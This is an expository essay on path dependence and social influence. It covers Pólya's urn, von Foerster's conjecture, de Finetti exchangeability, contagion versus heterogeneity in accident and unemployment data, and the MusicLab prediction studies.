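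## Why the process looks self-organised from inside and contingent from outside

Each visitor to the Music Lab saw one world and did not know there were others. People who live with a settled market, city or convention are usually in the same position. Chavalarias (2016) argues in *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden* that they tend to see an order with a reason behind it, while someone who knows how the process works sees an accident.

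*Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (2015), the French version of the essay, describes two social networks, A and B, that open on the same day with identical features and one user each. One at a time, users invite people who have never used a social network, and each person invited joins that user's network. All users are equally likely to send the next invitation. If A's user sends the first, A has two users to B's one, so the next invitation is twice as likely to come from A. In the essay's simulation of 1,000 sign-ups, A's share moves unpredictably at first and then settles near 80 percent.

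This is Pólya's urn with users in place of balls. Every final share is equally likely, so in two runs out of five, one of the two identical networks ends up with at least 80 percent of all users.

Users and analysts who know only this run will look for a reason why A leads. The next 1,000 sign-ups will typically move A's share by less than one percentage point, so something seems to hold it in place. A standard statistical test would make them more confident that there is a reason, since a fair coin almost never gives a split as uneven as 800 to 200. They could correctly conclude from the test that newcomers did not choose with even odds throughout, but they would be wrong to conclude that A is better.

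Chavalarias concludes that a system can have any number of stable attractors, especially when positive feedback makes it path dependent, and that random fluctuations alone may select one of them. Chavalarias also concludes that a user may see a self-organised order emerge, while an observer who takes no part may see the same process as the accidental selection of one attractor among many.

His example does not fit the first conclusion, because in Pólya's urn nothing pulls a disturbed share back to its old value. Urns with several stable shares, like the one in which buyers follow the majority of three, are better examples of multiple attractors. The second conclusion does hold for his networks. The third is harder to assess because it depends on what each observer could find out.

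### Von Foerster's conjecture

Chavalarias based the contrast between inside and outside on an idea that the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy attributes to Heinz von Foerster. Von Foerster founded second-order cybernetics, the study of feedback in systems that include their own observers. In 1976 he attended a seminar in Cuernavaca, Mexico, given by the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued that institutions can become alien to their own members.

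In Dupuy's account, von Foerster said that the ties between individuals can be more or less "rigid", or "trivial". When ties are more trivial, an observer who already knows what the others are doing learns less from watching one more person. Von Foerster conjectured that as ties become more trivial, the whole seems to its members to have a life of its own, beyond their control, while an outsider finds it easier to model.

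Von Foerster called a machine *trivial* if it always gives the same output for the same input, as a doorbell does. In a nontrivial machine, the output also depends on an internal state that earlier inputs have changed. In the two-network example, each newcomer acts as a trivial machine, because an invitation from A always leads them to join A. The market as a whole is nontrivial, because the effect of the next invitation on the shares depends on all the earlier ones.

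When 100 people choose between two networks by each tossing their own fair coin, an outsider who knows 99 of the choices can still only guess the last, and recording all the choices takes 100 yes-or-no answers. If rigid ties make everyone copy the first person, one answer is enough, because that person decided for the group before the other 99 had any say.

*Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information* (Muniesa, 2025) illustrates the idea by comparing a craft workshop with an assembly line. An engineer can easily model the line, but its workers find little meaning in what they do. The workshop means more to the people in it and is harder to model.

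Muniesa also could not find the conjecture in von Foerster's published work, even in the 1981 book Dupuy refers readers to. The book discusses what an experimenter can learn by making a nontrivial machine trivial, but not alienation, Dupuy's word for the members' sense of estrangement. Muniesa therefore credits the idea entirely to Dupuy. The source for what von Foerster said at the seminar is Dupuy's report of the conversation.

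Dupuy, Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan proved the conjecture in *Von-foerster's conjecture* (1987). They represented general systems of connected agents as probabilistic automata, machines that change state according to set probabilities. They then restated the conjecture in terms of information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof shows what follows from those definitions, but psychologists would have to determine whether a measure of information captures a person's sense of having no control.

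Suppose that, once the two networks have about 1,000 users between them, one newcomer joins A instead of B. This raises A's share by a tenth of a percentage point, and on average the difference persists, so A has about 1,000 more users by the time the networks reach a million. If newcomers chose independently, one person's choice would change A's total by only one. Rigid ties therefore give each user more influence over the outcome. But no user could notice this influence, and a user who had it could still feel powerless, because chance typically moves the share about nine times as far over the next 1,000 sign-ups.

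Chavalarias thinks that online recommendations make ties between people more rigid. According to a figure he cites, 60 percent of Netflix purchases follow a recommendation, but that alone does not show that people's tastes are becoming more alike. He also cites models based on Pólya's urn in which recommendations can either concentrate or diversify what people buy, depending on the algorithm's settings.

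### An urn and a coin with the same draws

Chavalarias treats the users' explanation as an illusion. In Pólya's urn, users cannot discover this even with a complete record of every sign-up.

Suppose two other networks involve no feedback. Their relative appeal determines the probability *p* that each newcomer chooses A, whatever earlier newcomers did. Chance sets *p* before launch, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and it never changes. The sign-ups are therefore like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

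In Pólya's urn, starting with one red and one blue ball, the sequence red, red, blue has probability 1/12. A coin that lands red with probability *p* gives that sequence with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 before the first toss, the average of this probability is 1/3 − 1/4, which is also 1/12. For any sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds, the average of *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is *k*! (*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, which is the urn's formula. Every possible history therefore has the same probability under both accounts, so we cannot tell them apart using any statistic calculated from the draws.

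A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering its results never changes their probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence with two possible outcomes has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random first. Draws from Pólya's urn are exchangeable, so the theorem applies to them. Pemantle describes their exchangeability as apparently a stroke of luck.

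The two accounts also lead to the same forecasts. Someone who believes in the coin and starts with no opinion about its bias should estimate the chance of red after *k* reds in *n* tosses as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After *k* reds in *n* draws, Pólya's urn contains *k* + 1 red balls out of *n* + 2, so the next draw has the same chance of being red. An observer convinced that A is better and one convinced that A was lucky would therefore bet identically on every future sign-up. If A has 80 percent of the first 1,000 sign-ups, both would expect its final share to be 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

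Watching more runs does not by itself show why final shares differ. Across the records of 10,000 pairs of networks, those shares would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The two networks in each pair may have started out identical, with feedback amplifying early luck, or they may have differed in appeal from the start. Both explanations predict the same records, including the order of sign-ups.

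To tell the accounts apart, an observer needs information beyond the draws themselves. The observer might know that two runs started alike. Two urns with the same starting contents end 33 percentage points apart on average, whereas two long series of tosses of the same coin end at the same share. The Music Lab's designers could make this comparison because they offered the same songs in every world and assigned visitors at random. An observer who instead knows the rule, for example that newcomers accept whatever invitation reaches them, does not need a second run.

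An observer can also intervene to test the two explanations. If the first eight newcomers all join A, both explanations lead to the same forecast for A's final share, 90 percent, because eight sign-ups in a row are either a lead that will persist or evidence that A is more appealing. Suppose instead that A's owner creates eight fake accounts on launch day, which send invitations like any other user. If invitations decide who joins, the expected final share is again 90 percent. If appeal decides, it stays at 50 percent, because the fake accounts provide no information about what newcomers like. Salganik and Watts ran a test of this kind when they inverted the songs' download counts.

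### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians faced the same problem when they studied accidents and disease. More workers have several accidents in a year than chance would explain if all were equally at risk. One accident may make another more likely, perhaps by leaving the worker injured or nervous, or some workers may have been more at risk all along.

*Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers derived the same distribution for the number of cases from different assumptions. In 1920 Major Greenwood and Udny Yule assumed that people differ in risk, and in 1923 Eggenberger and Pólya assumed that each case makes others more likely. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that the two distributions were the same, and he distinguished "true" contagion from the "apparent" contagion that results from differences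 between people.

Two different processes can produce the same distribution of accidents. Suppose workers have fixed accident rates that average one a year and follow an exponential distribution, so that many are fairly safe and a few are at high risk. In a year, half the workers have no accident, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. Now suppose instead that all workers start with the same rate of 0.69 accidents a year and that each accident raises a worker's rate by another 0.69. After a year, the proportions are the same.

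The dates of the accidents can distinguish these two factories. Half of all accidents happen in the first six months with fixed differences, but only 41 percent do with contagion, because the average rate rises as accidents accumulate. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, credits Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman with showing in 1951 that researchers need each individual's history to separate the explanations, not just the totals used in earlier attempts.

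Even the dates of the accidents help only if the observer knows that conditions were steady, or how they changed. If the machines in the first factory gradually sped up, so that every worker's accident rate doubled over the year, accidents there would follow exactly the same pattern over time as in the factory with contagion.

People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. The economist Heckman calls this true *state dependence* if unemployment itself damages their prospects. The state dependence is spurious if the cause is *heterogeneity*, meaning lasting differences between people, such as unmeasured traits that made some likely to lose jobs in any case. A temporary programme that keeps people in work could lower unemployment for years afterwards under true state dependence, but under heterogeneity the effect would end with the programme.

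Heckman uses urns to explain the problem. Each person has an urn, and drawing a red ball stands for a spell of work or some other event. In one version, the urns differ from person to person and never change. In another, all urns start alike, and each red draw adds red balls. If black draws add as many black balls as red draws add red ones, no amount of data on individual histories is enough to distinguish these urns from fixed urns whose contents vary across people according to a beta distribution. If the numbers of added balls differ, researchers can use the histories to tell the two cases apart, provided that nothing outside changes the contents.

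One study followed married American women from 1968 to 1974. Among 198 women aged 45 to 59, past work made later work more likely even after allowing for lasting differences between the women. Among 332 women aged 30 to 44, the effect was weak. Estimates that did not properly account for these differences greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. Past work and lasting differences therefore each explained part of the pattern, and considering only one would have led to a wrong estimate of its effect.

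Nerlove (2014), in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, notes that lasting differences between individuals may come partly from path dependence. The same is true of products. Suppose that network A gets ahead by luck, earns more from advertising and spends the money on better features. A user who joins in the fifth year because A is better has a good reason, but A is better because of its earlier lead. Someone whose records begin in the fifth year would see the difference in quality but not its cause.

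### When an insider can tell

Most urns are not exchangeable, so their draws do not look exactly like independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance of red. In *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1987) proved that, among two-colour urns in which the chance of adding red depends only on the current share of red, the draws are exchangeable in just three cases: Pólya's urn, an urn whose chance of red never changes, and a process in which every later ball copies the first.

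The proof shows why an urn's draws so rarely look like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose the draws are exchangeable, so that they do behave like such tosses, and let *f* be the urn function. The share of red then settles at the bias, which must be a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*. Now take an urn with very many balls and a share *x* of red. The next ball is red with probability *f*(*x*), and since one ball hardly changes the share, the chance of two reds in a row is about *f*(*x*) squared. If the coin's bias were uncertain, two reds in a row would be more likely than that, because the first red would suggest that the coin favours red. The bias must therefore be certain and equal to *f*(*x*).

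Since the urn settles at its bias, *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Hill and colleagues show that, except in the two simpler cases, *f* is continuous and always rises with *x*. If *f*(*x*) were greater than *x*, then *f*(*f*(*x*)) would be greater than *f*(*x*), which contradicts the first equation. The same argument rules out a smaller value. So *f*(*x*) = *x* for every share *x*, which is Pólya's rule.

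Hill and colleagues give a simple example in which the order of the draws matters. Their urn has *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, where *x* is the proportion of red balls and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the next ball added is red. If the urn starts with one red ball and two blue ones, red then blue has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, while blue then red has probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. A coin with a fixed bias would give both orders the same probability, so no such coin could produce these draws.

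Exchangeability is a little more common with more than two colours. In another of their examples, an urn starts with one red, one black and one green ball. A red draw adds a red ball. After a black or green draw, a fair coin decides whether to add a black or a green one. The draws are exchangeable, although this is not the ordinary three-colour Pólya urn. Chorbadzhiyska, Sariev and Savov (2025), in *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences*, study urns with infinitely many colours and find that the exchangeable ones are again extensions of Pólya's.

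In a market with strong feedback, a user with good records can notice that a fixed difference in appeal does not alone explain newcomers' choices. Suppose newcomers choose between two networks with probability proportional to the square of each network's number of users. A network with 60 percent of all users then attracts 69 percent of newcomers. Under Pólya's rule, or with a coin of fixed bias, it would attract about 60 percent. A few hundred sign-ups are usually enough to show the difference.

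This still does not prove that the leader was lucky. If A were steadily improving, its share of newcomers would also exceed its share of users. The user can rule out a constant difference in appeal from the records, but not a growing one. To rule out a growing difference, the user would need to know the rule, compare runs that started alike, or intervene.

The advantage Chavalarias attributes to standing outside comes from information that outsiders often have and insiders often lack. Someone who watches a single pair of networks from a distance, without knowing how people join, is no better placed than a member, and a member who learns how the invitations work knows as much as his outside observer.

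Learning how an outcome was selected may change very little, although Chavalarias points out that instruments for observing a whole society also alter it, because the people who use them belong to it. A driver who discovers that the island settled on the left because of a dog still has every reason to drive on the left.

### Why there is order, and why this one

Pemantle notes that economists who rediscovered the random limit of Pólya's urn named it "lock-in", while physicists named it "self organization". An outcome is self-organised if it arises from the way the parts of a system affect one another, without a plan or a leader. Self-organisation explains why there is an order at all, while contingency concerns why this order occurred and not another.

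An outcome can be both self-organised and contingent. In every stirred beaker of sodium chlorate, the same process gives nearly all the crystals the same handedness, so an observer inside a left-handed beaker would be right to call the uniformity self-organised. This doesn't imply that left-handedness also has a cause that operates every time.

In the same way, islanders who drive on the left have a sound reason to use the side that everybody else uses. People on an island that drives on the right have the same reason, so it cannot explain why the first island drives on the left. Chavalarias's view that the interpretation depends on the observer is too strong. The observer's position affects which of the two questions they think to ask and how much evidence they have, but not the correct answer to either.

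### Naming the winner early

Nobody could reliably predict a hit in the Music Lab before the first download. In *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) asked whether someone could predict one soon afterwards. They used the records of 18 groups of visitors. Eight groups saw download counts with the songs sorted by downloads (strong influence), eight saw counts with the songs in random order (weak influence), and two saw no counts.

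Their rule divides the mean number of downloads per song by the median after each download. The two are about equal when popularity is spread symmetrically, but a few hits raise the mean well above the median. The first time the ratio exceeded 1.10 after two downloads in a row, they predicted that the song then in the lead would win.

The rule produced a prediction after 1 to 8 percent of all downloads. It correctly identified a single winner in four of the eight worlds with strong influence, but in none of the eight worlds with weak influence and neither of the two groups without counts. In about five more worlds, the eventual winner was one of two to six songs tied for the lead. When Ormerod and Glass applied the rule to two worlds from the later experiment with older participants, it was right in one, and in the other the eventual winner was in second place.

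Naming one song out of 48 correctly half the time is much better than a random guess, which would be right about once in 48 attempts. All four successes fell in the worlds with strong influence, which would happen only about 2 percent of the time if successes were equally likely in any of the 18 groups. This supports the view that social influence makes an early lead more likely to last.

The threshold of 1.10 probably contributes little to this success. The median is zero until half of the 48 songs have at least one download, so the ratio is undefined before then, and once it is defined it is usually above 1.10 or close to it. The percentages that Ormerod and Glass list correspond to between 27 and 61 downloads in every group, including the two where nobody saw any counts. In practice, the rule means waiting until about half the songs have been downloaded and then choosing the leader. In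 the four worlds where it identified the winner outright, that leader already had between 7 and 13 downloads.

Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, report that the same rule succeeded much more often, in nine of ten markets with strong influence. Those ten appear to be the eight original worlds and the two later ones, in which the rule named the winner outright only five times. The higher figure may include ties or near misses, so about half is a safer rate for outright predictions.

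Their paper also uses a model to explain why early counts are informative. A buyer chooses between two items, giving weight *β* to appeal and 1 − *β* to current market share. When influence is strong and the items are equally appealing, a new market may stay balanced or become very unequal, and either outcome is fairly likely. If the market is still balanced a short time later, the chance that one item will dominate is about one in a thousand. Most of the uncertainty is therefore resolved near the start, as in Pólya's urn. For any *β* above zero, the shares would eventually return to the level that appeal alone would produce. With *β* = 0.1, however, the market would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve the distance from that level, so in practice the early lead lasts.

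Colbaugh and colleagues then tried to predict the final shares of the five most successful songs in each of the ten markets. The songs' shares among visitors who saw no counts explained less than half of the variation, while their shares after the first 15 percent of the record explained about 80 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of early shares, because the researchers chose the 50 songs by their final success and the early downloads are part of the final totals.

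Chavalarias reads the Music Lab and the study by Ormerod and Glass as the first experimental confirmation of von Foerster's conjecture. In his reading, the Music Lab shows that from inside, outcomes seem to develop on their own and nobody can foresee them, while the study by Ormerod and Glass shows that they become predictable from outside.

But both findings came from outsiders. Salganik and his colleagues found how unpredictable the songs' success was by comparing eight worlds, which no participant could do. Ormerod and Glass found more predictability because they made their predictions after the process had started, not because they were more distant from it. Participants could have made the same predictions, since every visitor to a world with strong influence could see which song was leading. Neither study asked participants whether the market seemed beyond their control, so the part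 of the conjecture about how the whole appears to its members remains untested.
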